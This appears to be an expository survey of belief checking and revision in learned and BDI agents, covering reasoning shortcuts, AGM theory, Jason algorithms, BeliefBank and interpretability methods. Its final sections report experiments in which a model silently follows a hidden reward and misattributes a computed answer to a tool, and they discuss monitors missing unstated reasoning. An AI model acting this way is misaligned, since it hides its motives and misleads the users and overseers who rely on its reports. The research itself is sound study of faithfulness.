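More images would not help, because the correct network and the one that swaps pedestrians and red lights make the same decision in every scene. Applying the rules in a different way would not help either. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) shows that shortcuts can occur whenever the rules allow a correct decision to follow from the wrong concepts, and that penalties and reasoning layers are both vulnerable. The error also affects formal verification. A proof that the car stops whenever the network outputs "pedestrian" would be valid for the swapped network, but it would establish that the car stops at red lights, not that it stops for pedestrians.

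This objection applies to some systems more than others. Marconato and colleagues note that shortcuts leave the accuracy and validity of the original decisions intact. Shortcuts also arise mainly where rules take the place of labels. The driving detectors learned from videos in which people had labelled each object, and the corridor robot's classifier learned from labelled images, so the training data fixed what each label meant. Such networks still make ordinary mistakes, and a constraint layer will not stop a false output that breaks no rule. But shortcuts are a serious risk for an engineer who hopes to use rules to avoid paying for concept labels.

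We can check in advance whether a set of rules permits reasoning shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with four kinds of image, A, B, C and D, which stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only constraints on the network are A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. If each kind of image must have a different digit, there are 24 possible assignments, and eight satisfy both equations, including one that swaps 1 and 2. Labelling B as 1 forces C to be 2 and leaves two possibilities. A label for either A or D then determines the rest. (The paper counts four possibilities after B is labelled, which is correct if two kinds of image may share a digit.)

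Takemura and colleagues wrote one program that searches for alternative meanings and another that adds rules until only the intended meaning is left. They proved that deciding whether a rule set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Proving a property of a ReLU network is also coNP-complete, but the search for alternative meanings covers a short list of concepts instead of a network's many units, so it is often much easier in practice.

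Marconato and colleagues review about ten remedies. Adding a rule can distinguish two concepts that the existing rules treat alike. If the car's rules also state that red and green lights never appear together, a network that outputs "red light" for pedestrians will violate them as soon as a pedestrian appears beside a green light. Training on a second task can have the same effect. If the corridor robot also had to sound a horn for people but not for crates, confusing the two would produce wrong decisions. Someone would have to supply the correct decisions for the new task, however.

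The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves, but this brings back the labelling work that the rules were meant to avoid. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts. A variant that requires less labelling gives the network a few labelled examples of each concept, and the network classifies new images by their similarity to those examples. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports significant improvements from this method with very few labels, including on real driving images.

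None of these remedies is yet reliable on realistic data. According to the review, researchers had tested four kinds on the driving task, including concept labels and similarity to examples, and none removed all the shortcuts. Engineers can also detect the problem, though not cure it, by training several networks on the same decisions and comparing their concepts. If two networks decide equally well but disagree about which objects are pedestrians, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are right, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

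### The cost of rules and of wrong rules

Giunchiglia and colleagues considered the effort of writing 243 rules negligible compared with that of labelling 22 videos of about eight minutes each. That is plausible for these rules, since most mention only two labels. It is less clear that experts could write more complex rules as easily, and each new label may need rules connecting it to many of the existing ones.

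The researchers kept only the rules that every human label in the dataset satisfied. This caught some mistakes in the rules, but it also meant that incorrect labels could exclude a correct rule. For example, they left out "an object cannot move towards and away from the vehicle at the same time" because some incorrect video labels contradicted it.

A rule can also be consistent with all the data but wrong for situations the data doesn't include. One of the 243 rules requires anything crossing the road to be a pedestrian or a cyclist, and another requires every object to have at least one of ten types, none of which is an animal. If a deer runs across the road, an unconstrained detector might output "crossing" and leave the type blank. With the rules in force, the system must label the deer a pedestrian or a cyclist, or label it as something else, such as a bus, that is not crossing. The output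 is guaranteed to satisfy the rules, but it cannot describe the deer correctly.

For similar reasons, the researchers excluded rules that people ought to follow but sometimes break, such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings". A layer that enforced this rule would have to misreport anyone who crossed elsewhere, either by placing them at a crossing or by removing the label that shows they are in the road.

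## The view that each updated belief state should be checked

Engineers can check what a learned component writes into the belief base before the agent acts, even if they cannot inspect the component's internals. A camera's label, another agent's message and a conclusion from an earlier turn are all stored there in the same readable form, so an ordinary program can compare them. A constraint layer cannot make this comparison because it works only on one network's scores for one image.

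The checker reads named statements, so the size of the network makes no difference, and nobody has to model the camera. If the checker is ordinary code, an engineer can also prove once that it never accepts a forbidden combination of beliefs. The rule then holds on every turn, whatever the network outputs.

Agiollo and Omicini propose a version in which a fast learned component looks for conflicts among the beliefs and symbolic tools then verify the revised beliefs. They expect the learned component to help because belief revision scales poorly, but they leave the idea to future work and report no implementation or test. The learned component can miss conflicts. If it flags two conflicting beliefs, a symbolic tool can confirm the conflict by looking up a rule. If it flags nothing, either the tool must search the whole belief base anyway or the check again depends on a learned component. The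 learned component can therefore save time when there is a conflict to repair, but any guarantee has to come from a complete symbolic check.

### From percept to belief

Agiollo and Omicini do not specify the symbolic check. Most of what it needs can be found in work on agent programming and belief revision. It makes sense to run the quickest tests first. In the table, near(object) is a belief that the corridor robot gets from a laser rangefinder.

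| Test | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Type and range | Is the statement well formed and its value possible? | A distance of −2 metres |
| Integrity constraints | Do the new percepts break a rule among themselves? | clear(ahead) and person(ahead) from one image |
| Stored beliefs | Do they break a rule together with what the agent already believes? | clear(ahead) arrives while the base contains near(object) |
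| Recent history | Could the world have changed this much since the last turn? | at(bay3), then at(bay9) a tenth of a second later |
| Source and confidence | How far should the agent trust this source on this matter? | A score of 0.52 for clear, in poor light |

An integrity constraint is a rule that every acceptable belief base must satisfy. The agent can immediately discard a percept that fails the range test. A broken constraint or an impossible jump shows that some statement is wrong but not which one, and the information about sources then gives the agent a reason to prefer one statement to another.

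After checking a percept, the checker can accept it, reject it, accept it and remove the older beliefs that conflict with it, or defer the decision and keep the percept out of the belief base until more evidence arrives. Deferring is safe only if the agent behaves safely in the meantime. The corridor robot can wait safely because it stops whenever clear(ahead) is absent. A robot with the plan "if not person(ahead), move" would keep driving while a person(ahead) percept was deferred.

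The history test can also require the same label several times in a row. Suppose the classifier wrongly outputs clear(ahead) for 1% of images that show a worker, and the checker accepts that label only after three consecutive images produce it. At ten images a second, this adds a delay of a fifth of a second. If the errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million, but errors on successive images of the same scene rarely are. For example, a classifier that always misses crouching workers will miss the same worker in all three images. Requiring repetition also delays correct warnings, so the robot should require it for clear(ahead) but accept person(ahead) at once.

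Beliefs can appear to conflict even though each was true when it arrived. This may be the case if the robot stored clear(ahead) two seconds ago and the rangefinder now reports near(object). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) distinguishes revision, where the agent learns more about an unchanged world, from updating, where the world has changed. Suppose an agent knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine but not both. The agent should conclude that there is no magazine if it is told that there is a book on the table, but not if it is told that a visitor has just put a book there. One solution is to store each belief with the time it refers to, so that the checker compares only beliefs about the same moment.

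*Automating Belief Revision for AgentSpeak*, by Alechina, Bordini and colleagues, describes a cruder method used by the Jason interpreter. After each round of perception, the interpreter's default function deleted every perceived belief that was missing from the new percepts. This keeps beliefs current but can hide a conflict. If the classifier misses a worker in one image, person(ahead) is deleted before any test can compare it with clear(ahead). A checker therefore has to run before this update or keep its own record of recent percepts.

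### Assertions on beliefs

Programmers have long used assertions, which are conditions written into a program that should be true whenever execution reaches them. *On the Validation of Belief–Desire–Intention Agents*, by Sudeikat, Braubach and colleagues, describes adding them to Jadex, a platform for BDI agents. A developer attaches a Java condition to a belief, goal or plan, and the software evaluates it whenever that element changes. A condition on a belief usually restricts its range of values. If a condition is false, the developer gets a warning that names the agent and the element.

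One example is a simulation in which robots mine ore on a distant planet. A sentry robot keeps a set of locations where ore may lie, and an assertion checks that this set is no larger than the number of ore deposits in the environment. The assertion gets the true number from the simulator. A real robot couldn't get that number this way, so it would need a fixed limit or a second sensor. The assertion would also pass if the set were the right size but every location in it were wrong.

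The mechanism is a debugging aid, since it issues a warning and leaves the belief in place. To protect the corridor robot, a failed assertion would have to prevent the agent from choosing a plan. Sudeikat and colleagues also caution that long computations in assertions slow the agent down and that a condition with side effects can disturb the behaviour it is meant to check, but they report no measurements of either effect. Their work shows that an existing BDI platform can run a check on every change of belief without the programmer having to call it in each plan.

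### What the theory of rational revision requires

A failed assertion does not tell the agent which belief to give up. The dominant theory of that choice is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs by a set K that already contains everything that follows logically from it. Cn(A) means all the logical consequences of a set A. Expansion, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), adds a statement p and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows. Revision adds p and keeps the result consistent, which means that all the beliefs can be true together. The model builds it from the other two operations:

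K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first gives up whatever implies that p is false, then adds p. Any rational revision must satisfy six basic postulates.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent accepts the new statement |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | It adopts nothing beyond the old beliefs, the new statement and their consequences |
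| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If there is no conflict, it gives nothing up |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | The result contains no contradiction unless p itself does |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the new statement makes no difference |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent satisfies all six of these postulates even if, whenever a new statement conflicts with its beliefs, it forgets everything except that statement and its consequences. A robot that did this on learning person(ahead) would forget which bay it was in and whether its battery was charged. Theorists therefore add a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, and the agent gives up its least entrenched beliefs first. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their value for explanation and inquiry, so that a law of nature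 outranks a single observation. For the corridor robot, the integrity constraints and the map of the building would rank above a label from the camera.

The success postulate does not suit an unreliable classifier. Suppose the base contains near(object), the classifier outputs clear(ahead), and by rule the two cannot both be true. Success requires the robot to believe clear(ahead). If the robot keeps the rule, it must drop near(object) to stay consistent, and it moves. When the rangefinder next reports, the robot drops clear(ahead) and stops. Its beliefs depend on which sensor reported last. Success is also the most disputed of the six postulates among theorists, who object that some statements are too implausible for any report to establish.

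### Operations that can refuse an input

David Makinson's screened revision protects a set of core beliefs. If a new statement contradicts the core, the agent ignores it. Otherwise, the agent revises its beliefs without changing the core. The corridor robot's core could contain its integrity constraints and its map. But a false core belief can become permanent. If the map is in the core and builders have put a wall across the corridor, the robot will reject every correct report of the wall.

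Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility limited revision*, worked out five ways to construct operations that do not always accept the input. The basic idea is to specify a set C of credible statements:

K ? p = K ∗ p if p is in C, and K ? p = K otherwise

So the agent either revises in the standard way or does nothing. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) adds a middle level, at which the agent stops believing the negation of the new statement but does not adopt the statement itself. The table shows what happens when the corridor robot believes person(ahead) and receives clear(ahead).

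| Level of clear(ahead) | Beliefs about the way ahead | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | clear(ahead) | Move |
| Second | Neither | Stop |
| Not credible | person(ahead) | Stop |

In the second row, person(ahead) must be removed because, together with the rule, it implies that the way is not clear. This is a formal counterpart of deferring. The robot has detected that its sources disagree and holds no belief about whether the way is clear.

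In a similar theory from *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision* (2019), a merely "allowable" statement does not change the agent's beliefs unless the agent already believes the opposite, because otherwise it already considers the statement possible. A robot that never treated clear(ahead) as more than allowable would never leave its bay. The engineer must therefore make the classifier fully credible under some conditions, for example when the rangefinder also reports free space.

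The theory does not specify those conditions. It also attaches credibility to statements and not to sources, so clear(ahead) has the same status whether it comes from a camera or a laser. To distinguish the two, an engineer would have to record the source as part of the statement or keep a separate credible set for each sensor. In other variants, the agent ignores any input that would destabilise its beliefs, as in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026), or accepts only part of an input. All these approaches give up success to keep consistency. None ensures that the remaining beliefs are true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the whole field as concerned with "consistency rather than truthfulness".

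### Repairing the corridor robot's beliefs

Suppose the robot's belief base contains at(bay3), battery(ok) and clear(ahead), the last from the classifier. The rangefinder now reports near(object) for the same moment. The rule that clear(ahead) and near(object) cannot both hold makes the beliefs inconsistent. A repair is minimal if putting back anything it removed would restore the contradiction. There are three minimal repairs here.

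| Removed | Kept | Action |
|---|---|---|
| clear(ahead) | near(object) and the rule | Stop |
| near(object) | clear(ahead) and the rule | Move |
| The rule | clear(ahead) and near(object) | Move |

All three keep at(bay3) and battery(ok), which are unrelated to the conflict. This selective repair is possible because the robot stores a short list of statements. In the AGM model, an inconsistent set contains every sentence in the language, since anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so the set no longer shows which beliefs the agent started with.

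Alechina and colleagues designed an algorithm for Jason that chooses among such repairs. It records why the agent holds each belief. A percept needs no support from other beliefs, while a conclusion has a list of the beliefs from which a plan or rule derived it. Each belief also has a preference, a whole number that is higher for beliefs the agent should keep. A percept takes the quality of its source, and a conclusion is only as good as the weakest belief that supports it:

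quality of a justification = the lowest preference among its supporting beliefs

preference of a belief = the highest quality among its justifications

Let the rangefinder have quality 3 and the classifier quality 1. The engineer writes the constraint as a rule that adds ~clear(ahead) whenever near(object) holds. The sign ~ means that the agent believes the statement to be false, which is stronger than not believing it. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

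1. It adds near(object), with preference 3.
2. The rule adds ~clear(ahead), which depends on near(object) and so also has preference 3.
3. The base now contains both clear(ahead), with preference 1, and ~clear(ahead), with preference 3. The algorithm removes clear(ahead), and the robot stops.

If the classifier had quality 4 instead, the algorithm would remove ~clear(ahead). The rule would add that belief again while near(object) remained, so the algorithm would also remove near(object), the weakest belief supporting ~clear(ahead). Because the agent can reject a new percept in this way, the method violates the success postulate, although it satisfies the other five basic postulates for its limited logic. The method never removes the rule, because it treats rules and plans as fixed parts of the program.

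The outcome depends entirely on the ranking. By default, the algorithm ranks percepts above messages from other agents, and newer information above older information of the same kind. The classifier and the rangefinder both deliver percepts, so under the default the algorithm keeps the latest report, and the problem that success caused returns. Alechina and colleagues let programmers replace the default, and anyone who uses a learned classifier should replace it.

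A repair that withdraws a belief can leave in place conclusions drawn from it. In their example, a share-trading agent hears from a trusted agent that a company's sales are up. Because it also believes that the company is well managed, it concludes that the shares are good to buy. Later it learns that the company is badly run. In one version of the algorithm, the agent keeps its conclusion as long as nothing contradicts it, while in the other, called reason maintenance, it drops any conclusion that has lost all its support. The corridor robot needs the second version, because if it had concluded from clear(ahead) that the route to bay 4 was open, it should stop believing this once it withdraws clear(ahead).

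The algorithm changes only beliefs, so intentions need separate treatment. Deleting a belief produces an event, and a programmer can write a plan that responds to that event by dropping an intention. The corridor robot chooses between moving and stopping on every turn, so losing clear(ahead) is enough to stop it. But a robot halfway through a long plan to drive to bay 4 could carry on after losing the belief that justified the plan.

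The third repair, removing the rule, is sometimes the right one. Jensen and Villadsen, in *Plan-belief Revision in Jason*, observe that an inconsistency can come from an incorrect plan, and they extend the algorithm to agents that add and remove plans while running. This matters more when a language model writes the plans. If a faulty plan adds clear(ahead) every time it runs, deleting the belief removes it only until the next run.

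### The cost of keeping beliefs consistent

The corridor example had one conflict and three repairs, but the number of repairs can grow exponentially. If a new statement creates twenty separate conflicts, each between two stored beliefs, the agent can resolve each in two ways, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 minimal repairs. A cautious agent without a ranking would keep only the beliefs that appear in all of them.

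*On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1992) examines how hard it is to decide whether a statement q follows from a set of beliefs after the set is revised to include a new statement p. For most of the revision methods considered, the problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, one level above coNP, the class that contains the problem of verifying a ReLU network. Finding one acceptable repair in which q does not hold is enough to answer "no", but confirming that a repair is acceptable can itself take an exhaustive search. Even a computer that could solve every NP problem instantly would probably need exponential time in the worst case.

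The method of Alechina and colleagues avoids this by limiting what the agent can believe. The belief base contains only simple statements and their negations, and the agent derives new ones only by applying plans and "if-then" rules forward. A contraction takes time proportional to kr + n, where n is the number of statements in the base, r is the number of plans, and k is the maximum number of beliefs that any conclusion depends on. With 1,000 beliefs, 200 plans and at most five supporting beliefs, kr + n is only 2,000. Ranking the beliefs adds time proportional to n log n + kr.

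Alechina, Jago and Logan (2008), in *Preference-based belief revision for rule-based agents*, proved that the method removes a least preferred set of beliefs. The method compares sets by the most valuable belief in each, so it will discard any number of camera labels to keep one rangefinder reading that is valued above them all.

The agent loses the ability to reason with alternatives. For example, it cannot store "a near object is a person or a crate". Suppose it has one rule that the way is not clear if a person is ahead, and another that the way is not clear if a crate is ahead. In full logic, near(object) and clear(ahead) would then conflict. The restricted agent finds no conflict unless the engineer adds the rule that a near object means the way is not clear. The algorithm therefore guarantees consistency only with respect to the rules as written.

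This restriction may be unnecessary for a small robot with a dozen beliefs, because a program can try every subset of them in a fraction of a second. The worst-case results matter more for an agent with thousands of beliefs and densely connected rules.

### Beliefs with evidence for and against

The methods so far force the agent to either hold or drop a belief. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that outputs from learned components may be better suited to probabilistic beliefs or to logics that tolerate contradictions, because networks are uncertain and often overconfident.

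Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu (2025), in *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty*, give each belief two whole numbers, one for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against. The agent believes the statement if the first is larger, believes its negation if the second is larger, and has no opinion if they are equal. Revision is addition:

(μ₊, μ₋) revised by (ν₊, ν₋) = (μ₊ + ν₊, μ₋ + ν₋)

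If the classifier gives clear(ahead) evidence of (3, 0) and the rangefinder adds (0, 5), the total is (3, 5), so the robot believes the way is not clear. The classifier's evidence stays on record, and the order of the reports makes no difference.

Archibald and colleagues chose these numbers over probabilities partly because exact probabilities are hard to assign to some kinds of uncertainty, and partly because the usual probabilistic models need a lot of computation. They use the numbers to analyse an agent before deployment. Their main example is a submarine that must find a pipeline, survey it and report back, and can do each task at one of three distances from the seabed. It sees better close to the seabed, but seaweed is more likely to block its thrusters there. The table gives the chance that each task succeeds.

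| Distance from the seabed | Find the pipeline | Survey without thruster failure | Send the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Near | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The best strategy is to search near the seabed and to survey and report from far above it. The mission then has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 probability of finishing. The probability that the submarine ends up believing it has found the pipeline, its thrusters work and its report has arrived is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The first figure is higher because the program counts the mission as finished once the submarine has tried to send the report.

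The worst strategy has a success probability of exactly 0 because of how the evidence is weighted. The submarine starts with evidence of (0, 3) about having found the pipeline, meaning 0 for and 3 against. A successful search from far above adds only 3 in favour, which is a tie, so the submarine never believes it has found the pipeline and never starts the survey. The modellers chose these weights, and a change of one unit would alter the result. Building the model took 170 seconds and checking the last property took 0.73 seconds. In a second example, where a drone surveys land for flooding, the building time rose from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours as the researchers added patches of land.

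Simple addition would cause trouble in a running robot's belief base. Suppose each image adds one unit of evidence for or against clear(ahead). After a minute of empty corridor at ten images a second, the total is (600, 0). If a worker then steps out and the classifier recognises the worker in every image, the robot goes on believing clear(ahead) for another minute. Each repeat of a mistake also counts as new evidence, so a fast camera can outweigh a slower and better sensor. An engineer could give old evidence less weight, but then the order of reports would matter again.

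Archibald and colleagues also assume that beliefs are independent, so evidence for person(ahead) does not reduce the evidence for clear(ahead), and the robot could believe both. Such a numerical belief base therefore still needs a separate check of its integrity constraints.

A contradiction-tolerant belief base, by contrast, keeps both conflicting beliefs. In paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply every other statement, so an agent can store both clear(ahead) and ~clear(ahead) without also concluding that its battery is flat. BDI languages already come close to this, because their interpreters only look statements up and apply simple rules. The corridor robot's first plan would become "if clear(ahead) and not ~clear(ahead), move", and in every other case the robot would stop. It would not have to decide which sensor was right, and an engineer could later see from the stored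 pair that the two had disagreed. However, the programmer must put both conditions into every guard that relies on a disputed belief, because a guard that tests only clear(ahead) would still send the robot forward. A model checker such as AJPF can find a guard that is missing a condition.

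## The view that agents can do without an explicit belief base

The checks described so far work on named statements or labels from a predefined list. Many newer agents have no such list. They connect a language model directly to tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a robot's motors, and the model chooses each step from the accumulated text.

### What these agents gain

The main argument for this design is that it handles tasks for which nobody could have written the belief base. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes agents that work through long, multi-step tasks with growing autonomy. Designers of such agents rarely know beforehand which facts will matter. Suppose the corridor robot's owner asks it to find out why the pump in bay 4 has been noisy since Tuesday. The answer may be in a maintenance note, which records that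 a technician fitted a bearing one size too small. A belief base built from statements like clear(ahead) and battery(ok) cannot represent that fact. A language model can read the note, write the fact down and act on it.

These agents still hold information about the world. Some of it is text, either in the conversation so far or in memory files that the agent writes and later rereads. Agiollo and Omicini observe that this text maps easily onto a belief base, even though the agents' designers seldom use the word "belief". Some information exists only as activations, the numbers the network computes while processing the text. The rest is in the weights the network learned during training.

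According to *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), a language model starts without a fixed set of beliefs. The text so far narrows down what a hypothetical author of that text would believe, including beliefs the text doesn't state, and the model continues accordingly. Later training has made assistants more consistent than this suggests, but their answers still depend on the preceding text.

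Facts in the weights are harder to locate. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a model usually keeps a fact right until many of its neurons are altered. Most of these neurons stand for ideas related to the fact, so they consider such facts distributed but readable. But one neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. A program can't look up or delete a fact stored this way as it could a line in a belief base.

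### The charge of eliminativism

In *The Cognitive Hourglass*, Ricci, Mariani and colleagues (2024) accuse this style of agent-building of "eliminativism", which treats higher-level concepts as unnecessary once the lower-level ones are understood. They point out that physics can explain the laws of chemical bonding, but chemists still use those laws. Similarly, they argue, a language model may implement beliefs, goals and plans, but engineers still need these concepts to design and understand an agent.

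They expect two kinds of harm. People who build and use agents think in terms of goals, beliefs and causes, but they have to steer a language model with prompts and examples, so their ideas no longer match the system's controls. Engineers also can no longer assemble a system from simpler parts whose behaviour they understand. Agiollo and Omicini agree with this criticism, but they acknowledge that agents built on learned models perform remarkably well and that ignoring the old concepts may do no harm in simple systems with few agents.

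Neither paper measures the harm, for example by comparing how long teams take to find a fault in each kind of agent. Builders can also reply that prompts are written in ordinary language, which has many words for goals and beliefs. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) supports this reply to some extent, since it finds that developers are reinterpreting the belief-desire-intention concepts for language models rather than discarding them. The objection about assembling systems from parts is harder to answer. The corridor robot's programmer can replace the docking plan and know that the movement plan is unchanged, but a new sentence in a prompt may affect any of the model's decisions.

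As a remedy, Ricci and colleagues propose a small set of concepts as a common layer between people and every kind of agent technology, similar to the Internet Protocol's role between applications and network hardware. Users would give the agent wishes and constraints, and the agent would return plans, explanations and facts. One way to build such an agent is a "generative BDI architecture", which keeps the belief-desire-intention cycle and uses generative models for some of its steps.

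They leave the design of this layer open, which matters a lot for verification. If the layer only translates for a language model, the "facts" it passes up are whatever text the model generates when someone asks about its beliefs. An engineer could read these facts, but they may not have determined the robot's last move. If the layer contains the belief base that the plans use, its facts determine the move.

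### Checking beliefs written as text

A program can check whether clear(ahead) conflicts with person(ahead) by looking up one rule. Beliefs written as ordinary sentences, such as "the path's free" and "someone is standing by the door", have no fixed form, so a checker must first interpret them. The usual tool is a natural language inference model, a network trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The checker is then itself a learned component without a complete specification.

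The problem grows with the size of the memory file. A file of 1,000 sentences contains 499,500 pairs, so a model that wrongly reports a contradiction in one pair out of a thousand would raise about 500 false alarms. Comparing pairs also misses some real contradictions. For example, "only Ana can open bay 4", "someone opened bay 4 at noon" and "Ana was nowhere near bay 4 at noon" cannot all be true, although any two of them can.

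Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, avoided much of this difficulty by fixing the sentences and the rules in advance. They put true-or-false questions about animals and plants to Macaw, a question-answering model, and stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. A solver then changed answers that clashed with others. Breaking any rule or changing any answer carried a penalty, and the solver looked for the lowest total.

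Suppose the model labels as true that a swallow is a bird (confidence 0.9), that it is a fish (0.6) and that it has gills (0.7). The confidences are invented, but the real model did produce the wrong answer about gills. Two rules, each with a penalty of 1, state that birds are not fish and that fish are not birds. A third, with a penalty of 0.8, states that fish have gills.

| Answers changed | Cost of changes | Cost of broken rules | Total |
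|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "Is a bird" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| "Is a fish" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "Is a fish" and "has gills" | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

The solver decides that a swallow is not a fish. (The real system also rescales the confidences so that they balance properly against the rules.) Kassner and colleagues measure consistency as

consistency = 1 − (rules broken / rules that apply)

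where a rule applies if the system believes its "if" part. At first all three rules apply and two are broken, so consistency is 1/3. After the change only "birds are not fish" applies, and consistency is 1. The system still believes that swallows have gills, because no rule forbids it.

A second mechanism deals with the errors that remain. The system adds to each new question for the model three stored beliefs about the same animal or plant, preferably those that would clash most with a wrong answer. Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but corrected its answer when the question included the fact that swallows are not fish.

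The test covered 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules. Both mechanisms made the answers more consistent and more accurate without retraining the model. The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because people labelled only the facts that did not follow from others, and the researchers used the rules to derive the remaining labels. Correcting an answer to fit the rules therefore makes it more likely to match a label derived from those same rules. The rules are also only approximately true, since some assume that neighbouring categories in a dictionary-like hierarchy never overlap.

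*BeliefBank* showed early on that a symbolic memory outside a language model can overrule it. The system treats the model as a noisy source of information, much as the belief revision methods for Jason treat a sensor, and the stored beliefs belong to the system as a whole. But the experiment only tested question answering. An agent that acts could store the corrected belief and still choose its next action based on the uncorrected one.

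### What would make an activation a belief

Some researchers look for beliefs inside the network, which would avoid relying on what the model writes. Their simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. If h is the list of activations while the model reads a statement, a typical probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

and interprets p as the probability that the model represents the statement as true. The weights w and the constant c come from training on statements that people have labelled true or false.

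A probe that predicts these labels well has found information in the activations, but not necessarily a belief. It may have learned to recognise statements that people often repeat, in which case popular misconceptions would score highly. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria that a representation should meet to count as belief-like. The table applies them to a corridor robot controlled by a language model.

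| Criterion | What it asks for | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The scores are mostly right where the model has enough information | "The way is clear" scores 0.9 just after a plain report of a person ahead |
| Coherence | Related statements have compatible scores | "The way is clear" scores 0.9 and "the way is not clear" scores 0.8 |
| Uniformity | The same representation works across subjects | The probe works for corridors but not for staircases |
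| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces its output | Changing the representation from "clear" to "blocked" leaves the robot's action the same |

Herrmann and Levinstein draw on experiments in which a single criterion was not enough to identify a belief representation. Accuracy has to be a matter of degree, because a representation that was right by definition could never reveal a false belief. An engineer can use accuracy to identify the representation, then read it in cases where the model may be wrong.

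Use matters most for verification. In the original corridor robot, use holds by construction, because plan 1 looks up clear(ahead) and moves the robot only if the entry exists. In a network, researchers have to establish use by experiment, and a result for one kind of situation may not carry over to another.

A probe also detects only what it was trained to detect. Other methods read out concepts without needing labelled examples of each one. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts out of a model's intermediate layers. It averages Jacobians, tables of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly, over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.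 In their preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. But a lens returns only words, not the full statements needed to express beliefs. If it returns "person", the model may represent that a person is ahead, that the person has left or that someone asked about people.

### Translating activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, obtain whole sentences. Their method uses two copies of the language model under study. The first receives an activation h and writes a description z of it. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of

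‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out important information leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative ones. The researchers measure success as the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after an initial stage in which the copies learned from ordinary summaries, and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

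The formula does not require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

False statements are a bigger problem. The descriptions often make visibly wrong claims about the input text, and this did not improve with training. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims were more often right when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several nearby words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and confirm important findings by other means. Their error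 rates cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. No one can calculate an error rate for claims about what the model believes, because the belief cannot be observed.

Researchers can still use descriptions of a model's activations to test whether a described belief affects behaviour, which is Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations at a single point in the text. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random change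 of the same kind. A similar attempt to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time. These descriptions can therefore identify a representation that the model uses, but not reliably enough to treat each sentence as an entry in a belief base.

### When the stated belief does not drive the action

A check on text relies on the agent acting on what it has written. The corridor robot's language model might write "there may be a person ahead, so I will wait" and then send the command to move. A monitor could catch that mismatch, but not one where the model wrote "the way is clear" while its activations represented a person and some other consideration led it to move. Researchers call a statement faithful if it reflects what produced the behaviour.

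Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report several cases of unfaithful statements. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out a sum with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated 491 before using the tool and relied on that result, and a separate method that traces influences through the network supported this. In belief-revision terms, the model correctly rejected a percept that conflicted with a better-supported belief, but its answer gave the user the impression that the number came from the tool.

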